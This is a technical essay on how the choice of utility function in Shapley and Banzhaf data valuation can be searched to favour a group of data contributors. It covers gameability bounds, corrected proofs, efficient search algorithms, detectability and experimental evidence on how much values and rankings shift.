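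For a given semivalue and favourability score, a candidate set $\mathcal{U}$ is *exactly gameable* if for every group $P$ some algorithm finds a utility in $\mathcal{U}$ that maximises $F(\psi(U); P)$. The algorithm may use the utility evaluations needed to compute $\psi(U)$ for each $U$ in the set, plus a number of further evaluations that grows at most polynomially with the number of items $n$.

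Any finite list meets this definition, because once the valuator has the values under every candidate utility, comparing them takes no further utility evaluations. The definition is of limited practical use for lists, though, since computing exact values generally requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions.

*$(\epsilon, \delta)$-gameability.* A candidate set is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-gameable if for every group $P$ some algorithm returns a utility whose score is within $\epsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The algorithm may use at most

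$$O\!\left(\frac{\text{poly}(n)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

utility evaluations.

Here $\epsilon$ is the shortfall the valuator will tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance of a larger shortfall. B's two best utilities in the table are 1.2 percentage points apart, so a valuator who set $\epsilon$ to 2 points might end up with either.

In Proposition 1, Diehl and Wilson state that a candidate set is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-gameable under aggregate value, by linear search, if its size doesn't grow with $n$. They assume that the utilities are bounded, meaning that under each one the scores of the best and worst coalitions differ by at most some fixed $r$. Accuracy and recall meet this condition because they always lie between 0 and 1. Squared error has no upper limit, but the valuator can cap it at a multiple of a naive model's error.

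### A corrected proof

The proposition is correct, but the proof in the preprint doesn't establish it. Diehl and Wilson estimate each value by drawing $B$ random coalitions of every size. They apply Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large error using only the variance of the estimate. This gives a failure probability proportional to $1/(B\epsilon^2)$, so reducing it to $\delta$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\delta$. They nevertheless conclude that a number proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$ is enough.

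For this step, Diehl and Wilson cite work by Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, who derived two separate sample sizes for estimating one player's Shapley value. If one knows only that the variance of the player's marginal contributions is at most $\sigma^2$, Chebyshev's inequality gives $\sigma^2/(\delta\epsilon^2)$. If one knows that the marginal contributions lie in an interval of width $w$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

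$$m \ge \frac{w^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The logarithm comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a failure chance of one in a thousand, $1/\delta$ is 1,000, while $\ln(2/\delta)$ is only about 7.6. Diehl and Wilson had already assumed bounded utilities, which is all that Hoeffding's inequality requires, so the repair is short. Here it is for the Shapley value.

The true score $F(U)$ can be estimated from $m$ random orders of the $n$ items. In each order, the items are added one at a time, and $X$ is the total of the improvements made by the members of $P$. The average of $X$ over all possible orders is exactly $F_{\text{agg}}(\psi(U); P)$, which is $F(U)$, so the mean of the $m$ totals is an unbiased estimate $\hat F(U)$.

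Each member's marginal contribution lies between $-r$ and $r$, so $X$ lies between $-|P|r$ and $|P|r$, an interval of width $2|P|r$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for each candidate,

$$\Pr\!\left(|\hat F(U) - F(U)| \ge \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\epsilon^2}{8(|P|r)^2}\right).$$

The chance that at least one of the $|\mathcal{U}|$ estimates is off by this much is at most $|\mathcal{U}|$ times the right-hand side. That product is no more than $\delta$ if

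$$m \ge \frac{8(|P|r)^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{U}|}{\delta}.$$

Now suppose that every estimate is within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth. Let $U^*$ be the best utility and $\hat U$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$F(\hat U) > \hat F(\hat U) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \ge \hat F(U^*) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} > F(U^*) - \epsilon,$$

so the search returns a utility within $\epsilon$ of the best. Each order requires $n+1$ coalitions, from the empty set to the full dataset, and each coalition requires $|\mathcal{U}|$ scores. The total is $m(n+1)|\mathcal{U}|$ utility evaluations. Since $|P|$ is at most $n$, this is within the limit in the definition. $\blacksquare$

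*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* includes the same kind of bound for a single datapoint, but sets the width of the interval to 1 when the utility is accuracy. Adding a datapoint could in principle change accuracy by anything from −1 to 1, so the width should be 2, and the stated number of samples is too small by a factor of four.

The argument also works for other semivalues if the valuator samples differently. For each member of $P$, the valuator draws a coalition size $k$ with probability $\binom{n-1}{k}w_k$, then draws a random coalition of that size without that member, and adds up the marginal contributions. The total lies in the same interval, so the same $m$ is enough.

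Diehl and Wilson also suggest that the bounded-range assumption could be weakened to a limit on the variance. A plain average would then bring back the $1/\delta$ dependence. The valuator could avoid this by splitting the samples into batches, averaging each batch and taking the median of the averages. This standard technique needs only a finite variance and still gives $\log(1/\delta)$.

The bound is very pessimistic. Suppose there are four candidates and a favoured group of 10 items, with utilities rescaled so that the values are shares and $r$ is 1. The formula then requires about 2.1 million random orders to get within 5 percentage points of the best with 99% probability. If adding data never lowered a coalition's utility, the group's total in each order would lie between 0 and $r$, and about 5,300 orders would be enough for a group of any size. Real models sometimes get worse with more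 data, but seldom so badly that every member of a group could swing the score across its whole range.

The number of orders $m$ grows slowly with the length of the list, because $|\mathcal{U}|$ appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 4 candidates to 400 raises $m$ by about 69%. An infinite set of utilities needs a different method.

The proposition doesn't cover rank or filter survival. A valuator can run the linear search with either, but a small error in the values can cause a large error in the ranks if many items have nearly the same value, as many probably will in a dataset of 1,000 patients.

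It also concerns the true values, but contributors' payments are based on estimates. A valuator who reports the highest of several estimates therefore also benefits from luck. Suppose four utilities give a group exactly the same share, and the valuator estimates each separately with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The highest estimate will on average be about 1 point too high. Reporting the highest of four estimates of a single utility, each made with new random orders, would have the same effect. This matters when the estimates are noisy. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* reports that for 20 pictures of clothing, estimates from 1,000 random orders still varied too much between runs relative to the values themselves.

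### Finding the best utility may gain nothing

"Gameable" suggests that someone stands to gain, but neither definition requires it. A candidate set with only one utility in it is gameable, since the search returns that utility. So is a set that contains only MSE and $R^2$, which always give the same shares. Proposition 1 is about the cost of finding the best candidate, and a separate quantity measures what is at stake. Diehl and Wilson call it the range, the difference between the highest and lowest favourability scores in the set:

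$$\text{range}(\mathcal{U}; F) = \max_{U, U' \in \mathcal{U}} \big[F(\psi(U); P) - F(\psi(U'); P)\big].$$

In the house-price example, the range is 3.3 percentage points for A, 9.7 for B and 8.2 for C. Even this range can overstate the benefit of cheating, because an honest analyst wouldn't usually pick the group's worst utility. If the honest choice is plain MSE, B gains the full 9.7 points from the search, while A and C gain nothing because plain MSE already gives them their best result.

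The size of the range depends on both the data and the list. Tamine and colleagues compared the Shapley rankings of 100 datapoints from a breast cancer dataset under several metrics. The rankings under accuracy and F1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.95, so a valuator choosing between those two could barely change the ranking. The correlation between accuracy and negative log-loss, which scores the predicted probabilities instead of the yes-or-no decisions, was −0.59. Adding negative log-loss, also a respectable metric, to a list of accuracy and F1 would therefore let the valuator change the ranking much more.

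### Rescoring the same trained models

Training the model usually takes most of the time in a utility evaluation, and calculating a metric from the trained model's predictions takes almost none. If the candidates differ only in the metric, the valuator can train each model once and score it with every metric on the list. A search over four candidates then usually takes little more time than a single valuation, although it counts as four times the work under the definitions, which count utility evaluations.

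The house-price table is a small example of this. The analyst measured eight test errors, one per coalition, and can calculate all four utilities from them. RMSE is the square root of a number already in the table, and the fallback rule sets three of the utility values to zero. The search required no more training than an honest valuation under plain MSE.

Sampled orders can be reused in the same way. Maleki and colleagues point out that one random order can be used to estimate every player's value without weakening the bound for any of them. It can also be used for every candidate utility, because the proof above doesn't require the estimates for different candidates to be independent. With 100 datapoints and 1,000 random orders, a valuation trains up to 100,000 models. Four separate valuations would train up to 400,000, but reusing the orders keeps the maximum at 100,000. The valuator can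 then discard the models and keep only their predictions. For 50 test cases, these are at most 5 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop, and the valuator can calculate new metrics from them months later.

Tamine and colleagues used this design, which they call aligned sampling, so that any difference in the rankings would come from the metric and not from sampling noise. They fixed the learning algorithm and the test set, generated one pool of random orders, and reused it for every metric. A full estimation for 100 datapoints, including five independent repetitions, took about 15 minutes on an Apple M1 machine. Sharing the orders also helps a dishonest valuator, since sampling errors common to two candidate utilities tend to cancel when the valuator compares them.

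Using several metrics sometimes requires extra training. Tamine and colleagues kept drawing orders until the estimates had settled for every datapoint under every metric, so the slowest metric determined how long they ran. Stopping early within an order can also be delayed, because accuracy may level off while F1 is still changing, and the valuator then has to keep training until both have settled.

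Changing the learning algorithm takes more computation. An analyst who switches from ordinary least squares to ridge regression for small coalitions has to retrain on those coalitions, although they are the quickest to train on. Replacing the algorithm for all coalitions means retraining on every one and, unlike the choices above, also changes the final model. Tamine and colleagues tried this by replacing logistic regression with a small neural network, keeping accuracy as the metric, and concluded that the rankings varied less than when they changed the metric.

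Their own figures give that conclusion little support. On the four datasets they tested, the Spearman correlation between the two algorithms' Shapley rankings ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. (Spearman's measure, like Kendall's, is 1 for identical orders.) Switching from accuracy to F1 on the same datasets gave correlations of 0.99, 0.85, 0.71 and −0.20. The metric mattered more than the algorithm only on the Titanic passenger dataset, though random variation in training the network accounts for some of the disagreement between algorithms. A valuator would still have good reason to try different metrics first, because that takes much less work than trying different algorithms.

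### Why the chosen utility does not reveal the search

Suppose the analyst publishes the values under RMSE with the fallback rule, along with the code, the data and a paragraph defending both choices. B's rivals rerun the code and get the same numbers. An honest analyst who had never considered any other utility would have published the same material, so no test of it can show whether the analyst chose the utility to favour B. Diehl and Wilson call selecting from a fixed set of justifiable utilities one of the "simplest and hardest to detect" forms of manipulation.

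The rivals could correctly object that the chosen utility is suspiciously good for B, but an analyst who had chosen any other utility in this example could face the same accusation, because each is the best available for someone. Plain MSE is best for A and for C, MSE with the fallback rule is best for A and B together, and plain RMSE ties for best for B and C together.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a similar search in another area of machine learning. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* studies lenders who explain a refusal by describing a change that would have led to approval. In one example, a woman of 30 with a temporary job is refused a loan, and the lender has five possible explanations. It would normally prefer the one that changes the fewest facts about her, but that one changes her gender. After seeing the list, the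 lender announces a different rule, which is to pick the explanation closest to her actual circumstances on a standard measure of distance. This selects an explanation in which she has a permanent job, earns slightly more and is a year older. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the explanation that changes her gender. Anyone who checks the choice against the announced rule will find it correct, but Hinns and colleagues observe that reproducing a reported explanation doesn't rule out selective disclosure.

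In that example the model stays fixed and only the ranking rule changes, as in a search over metrics. *X Hacking* (2024) covers a search that changes the model, in which an analyst uses automated tools to build many models that perform well enough, then reports one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen beforehand. An outsider could at least ask why the analyst chose that model over a more accurate one, whereas a valuator can keep the best model and change only how they divide the credit.

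The closest parallel is measuring whether an algorithm discriminates. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, use the term "inter-metric fairness hacking" for trying different fairness metrics until one gives the desired answer and reporting only that one. They discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings could be true at once, and Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of hacking. Each side reported a metric that supported its case, but that doesn't show whether anyone had searched for it.

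They compare the practice with p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses and reports the one that happens to look significant. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, but no such correction would work here. P-hacking produces findings that are false by chance, and more data tends to expose them. B's 35.4% is the correct Shapley share under RMSE with the fallback rule, so further checking would not overturn it. A correction would also require the number of utilities the valuator tried, which only the valuator knows.

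Repeated valuations could provide some evidence that a valuator is favouring B. If a marketplace honestly chose one of four utilities every three months, with each equally likely, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of picking the one that most favours B five times in a row. But a valuator that used the same utility every time could say it was being consistent, and one that needed to favour B only once would leave no pattern to find.

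## Searching families of utilities too large to list

The linear search values the data under each candidate utility in turn, which works well for a list of four. The list can be much longer for the analyst with 1,000 records and 100 input variables, who needs a fallback rule for coalitions of fewer than 100 records. If the analyst treats every coalition below some cutoff size as untrained, there are 100 possible cutoffs. If the analyst can choose between ridge regression and an untrained model separately for each size from 1 to 99, there are $2^{99}$ possible rules, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. A cost ratio $p$ that can take any value between 0.5 and 0.6 gives infinitely many utilities.

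Diehl and Wilson show that a valuator can efficiently search each of the three families for the utility that gives a group the highest total value, using a different method for each.

### Every cutoff from one valuation

To compare cutoffs, the valuator only has to keep some averages from a single valuation. For each item $i$ and each size $k$, let $X^-_{i,k}$ be the average utility of the coalitions of $k$ other items, and let $X^+_{i,k}$ be their average utility after $i$ joins. Any semivalue is then

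$$\psi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k} w_k \left(X^+_{i,k} - X^-_{i,k}\right).$$

The preprint's basic sampling routine omits the binomial coefficient, but its later algorithm and its proofs include it. Under a cutoff $c$, every coalition with fewer than $c$ items gets the utility of having no data, $U(\emptyset)$. The valuator therefore replaces $X^-_{i,k}$ with $U(\emptyset)$ wherever $k < c$, replaces $X^+_{i,k}$ with $U(\emptyset)$ wherever $k + 1 < c$, and adds up the terms again. This procedure, the preprint's Algorithm 3, requires no new training.

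These are the averages for the house-price example, with 100 minus the MSE as the utility. Each cell gives the average before and after the contributor joins.

| Contributor | Joins nobody | Joins one other | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 36 | 35 → 69.5 | 91 → 96 |
| B | 0 → 19 | 43.5 → 77.5 | 75 → 96 |
| C | 0 → 51 | 27.5 → 83 | 64 → 96 |

With no fallback rule, a contributor's Shapley value is a third of the sum of its three improvements. A cutoff of 2 removes the first improvement and measures the second from zero, so B's value becomes (77.5 + 21)/3 = 32.83, as before. With a cutoff of 3, a model is trained only on the full dataset, so everyone gets 32. B's share is therefore 25.7% with no fallback rule, 34.2% with a cutoff of 2 and 33.3% with a cutoff of 3. The best cutoff can be in the middle, so the valuator has to check them all. For 1,000 records and 100 cutoffs,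 this takes only about 100 million additions.

The earlier sampling bound requires only 48% more random orders for 100 cutoffs than for 4 candidates if the valuator accepts a 1% chance of failure.

Diehl and Wilson's sampler draws separate coalitions for each item and size, so valuing 1,000 items takes at least 2 million utility evaluations. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, instead estimate two separate averages for each item, one over coalitions that include it and one over coalitions that don't, so one coalition's score can update the estimates for all items. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, extend this idea to every semivalue. For the Shapley value, they prove that the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows as $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of items.

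Li and Yu wanted to let practitioners estimate several semivalues at once and keep the one that performs best. A valuator could use the same stored averages to find the combination of semivalue and cutoff that most favours a group.

Good sampling practice also happens to help with this search. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* recommends sampling small coalitions more heavily, because the effect of adding an item to them tends to vary more. One schedule it suggests draws coalitions of size $k$ in proportion to $1/(k+1)$. With 1,000 records, about 69% of the draws would then be of coalitions with fewer than 100 records, the ones a cutoff affects.

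### A separate rule for each size

Choosing a rule separately for each coalition size gives far too many combinations to check. The valuator can avoid checking them all by working out how much each coalition's utility contributes to the group's total.

Take a coalition $S$ of $k$ items, $l$ of which belong to the favoured group $P$. As before, its utility counts for members with weight $w_{k-1}$ and against non-members with weight $w_k$. The group has $l$ items inside the coalition and $|P| - l$ outside it, so

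$$F_{\text{agg}} = \sum_{S \subseteq D} \alpha(k,l)\,U(S), \qquad \alpha(k,l) = l\,w_{k-1} - (|P|-l)\,w_k.$$

The preprint gives this coefficient in two other forms, one in Algorithm 4 and one in the proof of Proposition 2. Both are wrong because they use the number of coalition members outside the group, $k - l$, instead of the number of group members outside the coalition.

Each term in this sum involves one coalition and therefore one size, so the group's total is a fixed part from the large coalitions plus a separate part for each small size. The best rule for coalitions of 37 records doesn't depend on the rule for coalitions of 38, so the analyst can make 99 separate choices between two options instead of comparing $2^{99}$ combinations.

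For the Shapley value, the part that comes from size $k$ is the average, over all coalitions of that size, of

$$\left(\frac{l}{k} - \frac{|P|-l}{n-k}\right) U(S).$$

The first fraction is the group's share of the coalition, and the second is its share of everyone outside the coalition. The group gains when coalitions in which it is over-represented have high utility. If all coalitions of one size have the same utility, the positive and negative terms cancel and that size contributes nothing. The analyst should therefore treat a size as untrained whenever it would otherwise lower the group's total.

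| Contributor | From single contributors | From pairs | From the full dataset | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | −7.17 | 32 | 25.17 |
| B | −8.17 | 0.83 | 32 | 24.67 |
| C | 7.83 | 6.33 | 32 | 46.17 |

B's value is highest if the analyst treats only single contributors as untrained. A's value is highest, at 32.33, if the analyst trains on single contributors but not on pairs. The analyst could not defend that second rule, because it would mean that one contributor's data is enough to train on but two contributors' data is too little.

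The figure of $2^{99}$ overstates the valuator's freedom, because a credible rule would probably change in only one direction as coalitions grow, for example from an untrained model to ridge regression with a strong penalty and then to ridge regression with a weaker one. With those three options in that order, there are 5,050 rules for coalition sizes 1 to 99. The valuator can check them all by adding up stored contributions.

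For larger datasets, the valuator estimates each size's contribution from a sample of coalitions and trains on each one under every available option. Proposition 2 states that such a family is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-gameable under aggregate value, provided that the number of options per size doesn't grow with the dataset. The preprint's proof doesn't calculate a sample size, but Hoeffding's inequality gives one. Suppose there are $K$ small sizes with $q$ options each, and utilities have a range of at most $r$. For the Shapley value, the valuator can subtract $U(\emptyset)$ from every utility without changing the result, so each sampled term lies between $-r$ and $r$. If every estimated contribution is within $\epsilon/(2K)$ of the truth, the chosen rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best. This happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of coalitions sampled at each size is at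 least

$$\frac{8K^2r^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2Kq}{\delta}.$$

The total number of evaluations is $Kq$ times this, which is polynomial in $n$ because $K$ is at most $n$.

As with a finite list, the rule with the highest total also gives the highest share under the Shapley value, but not necessarily under the Banzhaf value.

### Only the ends of a cost range matter

Let $t = p/(1-p)$, so that net benefit is the true positive rate minus $t$ times the false positive rate. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, $t$ goes from 1 to 1.5. Let $T_P$ be the group's total value when the utility is the true positive rate alone, and $F_P$ its total when the utility is the false positive rate alone. By linearity, the group's total under net benefit is

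$$F_{\text{agg}} = T_P - t\,F_P.$$

This is a straight line in $t$, so its highest point on any interval is at one end. The lowest allowed $p$ is best for the group if its data raises the false positive rate on balance, and the highest allowed $p$ is best if its data lowers that rate. Proposition 3 uses this fact to show that the infinite family of cost ratios is gameable, and Algorithm 5 compares the two ends without extra training. The preprint's printed formula adds the false-positive term, but its definition subtracts it. The best choice is at an end either way, but anyone who followed the printed formula could pick the wrong end.

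The same approach works for shares. Suppose the only suppliers are the two hospitals from the earlier example. The first is worth 30 points of true positive rate and 12 of false positive rate, and the second is worth 20 and 4.

| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital's value | 18 | 12 |
| Second hospital's value | 16 | 14 |
| First hospital's share | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| Second hospital's share | 47.1% | 53.8% |

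The second hospital's value is higher at $p = 0.5$, but its share is higher at $p = 0.6$, because the first hospital loses more. Dividing by the total can therefore change which end is best, but it can't move the best choice inside the interval. To see why, let $T_D$ and $F_D$ be the totals for all the data. The group's share and its derivative are

$$s(t) = \frac{T_P - t\,F_P}{T_D - t\,F_D}, \qquad s'(t) = \frac{T_P F_D - F_P T_D}{(T_D - t\,F_D)^2}.$$

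The numerator of the derivative doesn't contain $t$, so the share either rises throughout the interval, falls throughout it or stays constant.

This argument fails if the total value reaches zero somewhere in the interval. For the two hospitals, that happens at $p \approx 0.76$. As $p$ approaches that point from below, the second hospital's share grows without bound and the first's becomes negative without bound, so an interval containing the point has no best choice. Under the Shapley value, the total is the final model's net benefit minus that of the model with no data, so it stays positive as long as the final model has the higher net benefit at every $p$ in the interval.

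The meaning of $p$ also depends on how the analyst calculates the true and false positive rates. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, define $p$ as the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. A $p$ of 5% then means that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Their worked examples count true and false positives as fractions of all patients, as does the formula in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*. Diehl and Wilson define the true positive rate among ill patients and the false positive rate among healthy ones, although Algorithm 5 calculates false positives as a fraction of the whole test set.

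This difference can reverse the sign of a contribution. Assel and colleagues compare two tests for a disease that 20% of patients have. One catches 50% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, while the other catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. Suppose adding a hospital's records turns a model like the first test into one like the second. As fractions of all patients, true positives rise by 0.09 and false positives by 0.36, so the records help only if $p$ is below 0.2. As separate rates among ill and healthy patients, both rise by 0.45, so the records help whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Two analysts who both reported "net benefit at $p = 0.3$" could therefore disagree about whether the hospital's data made the model better or worse.

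A valuator can also search cutoffs and cost ratios together. For each cutoff, the best $p$ for the group's total is at one end of its range, so the valuator needs to check only 200 candidates to search 100 cutoffs with every $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6.

### Families without such a shortcut

Even with only one number to choose, the best choice may not be at either end of its range. In the earlier example, a client pays for the house-price model only if its MSE is at or below some limit. Each row of the table gives the Shapley shares for one limit. We will use the last two columns shortly.

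| MSE limit | A | B | C | Weight under MSE | Weight under RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| 49 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| 36 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.2% | 12.5% |

A's share rises and falls several times as the limit tightens, and is highest somewhere between the two ends. Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, found the same pattern in voting, where a coalition wins if its members' combined weight reaches a quota. With eight voters of weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, the power of the voter with weight 8 peaks at quotas of 8, 24 and 40 and drops to zero at 16, 32 and 48. They proved that a quota equal to a voter's own weight always maximises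 that voter's Shapley value. But if the quota has to stay within a narrower range, the best choice may be anywhere in it. They also proved that checking whether a given quota is the best one for a voter is computationally hard in general.

Diehl and Wilson give no algorithm for searching the set of all increasing transformations of a score. But in the house-price example, the table is enough to find bounds on the shares. The full dataset has the lowest error and the empty coalition the highest, so any increasing transformation is equivalent to a weighted average of these seven contracts. Each contract's weight is the fraction of the total improvement gained by moving from the next worse score to the contract's limit. Under the MSE, for instance, moving from 100 to 81 accounts for 19 of the 96 units of improvement. By linearity, the Shapley shares are the same weighted averages of the shares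 in the table, which gives A 26.2% under the MSE and 22.9% under the RMSE, as before.

Therefore, no increasing transformation can give A more than half of the total or C less than a third. A transformation with one very steep step can get arbitrarily close to these limits, but it would be hard to justify without a contract that paid that way.

With real data, some coalitions often score higher than the full dataset. A transformation can stretch those higher scores without changing the total to divide, so a group's share may have no upper limit. A useful search would have to consider only transformations that someone could defend.

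Ranks are harder to search than totals, even for cost ratios. Suppose three records contribute 10, 4 and 21 points to the true positive rate, and 0, −5 and 10 points to the false positive rate. At $p = 0.5$ their values are 10, 9 and 11, and at $p = 0.6$ they are 10, 11.5 and 6. The first record ranks second at both values of $p$, but first when $p$ is between about 0.524 and 0.545. Tamine and colleagues show that when a utility mixes two metrics, the ranking changes only at a finite number of points, where two items' values cross. A valuator with exact values could calculate these points and check each interval between them. This is less reliable with estimated values. Propositions 1, 2 and 3 don't cover rank or filter survival.

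If an infinite family has no structure to exploit, the valuator can only try some of its members. Diehl and Wilson point out that the best of these may be far from the best in the whole family. For example, a valuator favouring A who tried only MSE limits of 90, 60 and 30 could give A at most a third of the total, and would miss the limits that give A half.

That would still be about $71,000 more from a $1 million pool than A gets under plain MSE. A dishonest valuator only needs a utility that is better than the honest choice, so the lack of a guarantee may not matter much to them. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know how far the values could move, because trying only some of the utilities can make the range look smaller than it is.

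## How far values move in experiments

The invented house-price figures show that the choice of utility can change who gets paid, but not how much it matters with real data. To test this, Diehl and Wilson measured payments and ranks under several utilities, and Tamine and colleagues compared rankings under standard metrics. Both found large shifts, though some datapoints and some rankings hardly moved. This pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers, some of which have serious problems.

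### Payments and ranks under three open choices

Diehl and Wilson used three classification datasets and two regression datasets. They gave priority to medical and social data, where arbitrary values raise the most serious ethical concerns. They trained logistic regression models for classification and ridge regression models for regression, and estimated the values by stratified sampling, which draws separate coalitions for each datapoint and coalition size. They then changed one part of the utility at a time:

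- *Fallback rule.* Coalitions below a cutoff count as untrained, for cutoffs up to 10% of the dataset.
- *Regression score.* The utility uses either MSE or RMSE.
- *Cost ratio.* The utility for classification is net benefit, with 100 values of $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6.

A datapoint's gap is the difference between its highest and lowest payout, in units that make the average payout 1. In the credit dataset, the median gap across fallback rules was about 5, and some people's gaps were close to 15. If 1,000 people shared a $1 million pool, the average payment would be $1,000 and the median gap would be about $5,000. In every dataset, most datapoints' payouts depended heavily on the utility, though some hardly changed.

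Shifts this large are hard to produce without negative payments. With only two cutoffs and no negative payments, if half of the 1,000 people gained or lost at least $5,000 when the cutoff changed, those 500 people would receive at least $2.5 million over the two valuations. The two pools hold only $2 million. The argument is less strict with more cutoffs, but neighbouring cutoffs usually give similar values. Shifts would probably be smaller than Diehl and Wilson report in a marketplace that paid nothing for negative values and scaled the other payments to fit the pool.

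The size of a reported change also depends on the unit. An average payout of 1 is the full model's improvement over having no data, divided by the number of datapoints. Suppose a default rule gets 78% of credit decisions right and a model trained on 1,000 people gets 81%. The average value is then 0.003 percentage points, so a change of 0.015 points is five average payouts. If the default rule got only 51% right, the total improvement would be 30 points, and the same change would be half an average payout. The instability is real for anyone paid in proportion to their value, but a gap of 5 may mean that the model learned little from the data rather than that the values themselves changed much.

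Sampling error could also account for some of the gap. The difference between a highest and a lowest estimate is never negative, so noise tends to inflate it. Diehl and Wilson don't report how many coalitions they sampled, or standard errors for the gaps. In the credit example with a total of 3 points, suppose that a person's marginal contributions to small coalitions have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the valuator samples 10 of them for each coalition size. The part of the payout that comes from joining coalitions of fewer than 100 people then has a standard error, in average payouts, of

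$$\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{100 \times \frac{3^2}{10}} \approx 3.2.$$

Fallback rules alter this part, so noise alone could produce gaps of several average payouts. Even 10 samples per size would take 20 million utility evaluations for 1,000 people, but Diehl and Wilson say their essential experiments can run on a laptop in less than a day. A smaller dataset would allow more samples per size and reduce the error, but the true median gap could still be well below 5.

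A valuator would usually want to help a supplier with many datapoints, not just one person. Diehl and Wilson therefore also measured payouts for 100 random groups, each containing 10% of a dataset. From a chart of the results, they conclude that a valuator could favour demographic groups without some members' losses offsetting other members' gains. Random groups can't establish this, because their members share nothing that would make their values rise together, so much of the change should cancel out. If 100 people's payouts each changed by 5 units, independently and in random directions, the group's total would typically change by about 50 units, compared with 500 if they all changed in the same direction.

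Even that would move the group's share of a 1,000-person pool from 10% to about 5% or 15%. One hospital's patients have more in common than a random group does, so their values could shift further in the same direction, but testing this would require real groups.

Each of the three choices also changed ranks. Some datapoints kept almost the same rank, but the median datapoint could move substantially. Fallback rules affected Shapley ranks particularly strongly and Banzhaf ranks much less, because Banzhaf puts less weight on small coalitions. Switching between MSE and RMSE, or changing the cost ratio, affected Shapley and Banzhaf ranks about equally.

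The effect on data cleaning was smaller. When cleaning removes the lowest-valued 10% of a dataset, between 2% and 5% of all datapoints are kept under some utilities and deleted under others. In a dataset of 1,000, that is 20 to 50 points. Every utility deletes 100 points, so each point saved by a switch is replaced by another, and a switch can change at most 10 to 25 of the 100 deletions. A valuator could still save a few points near the cutoff, and the switch would be harder to notice because most of the deletions would stay the same.

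### Rankings under accuracy, F1 and log-loss

Tamine and colleagues tested how the choice between standard classification metrics affects data values. They took 100 training points and 50 test cases from each of eight datasets, trained logistic regression models, and changed only the metric. The table gives Kendall correlations between the rankings produced under different metrics, averaged over five estimates. Log-loss is negated so that a higher score is better.

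| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAST | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| TITANIC | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| CREDIT | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| HEART | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| WIND | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPLANES | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
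| POL | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

If there are no ties, two rankings with a Kendall correlation of $\tau$ put a fraction $(1-\tau)/2$ of all pairs in opposite orders. Under Shapley, switching from accuracy to F1 thus reverses 2.5% of pairs on BREAST and 73.5% on CREDIT. On CREDIT, the accuracy ranking is closer to the reversed F1 ranking than to the F1 ranking itself.

Banzhaf values were steadier than Shapley values when the utility function changed from accuracy to F1 on seven of the eight datasets, but less steady on POL. Banzhaf had no overall advantage when the change was from accuracy to log-loss. The correlation between values computed with those two metrics averaged 0.03 for Shapley and 0.04 for Banzhaf across the eight datasets. Other pairs of metrics sometimes produced similar values. Under Shapley, the correlation between accuracy-based and recall-based values was at least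 0.98 on four datasets, though only 0.07 on CREDIT.

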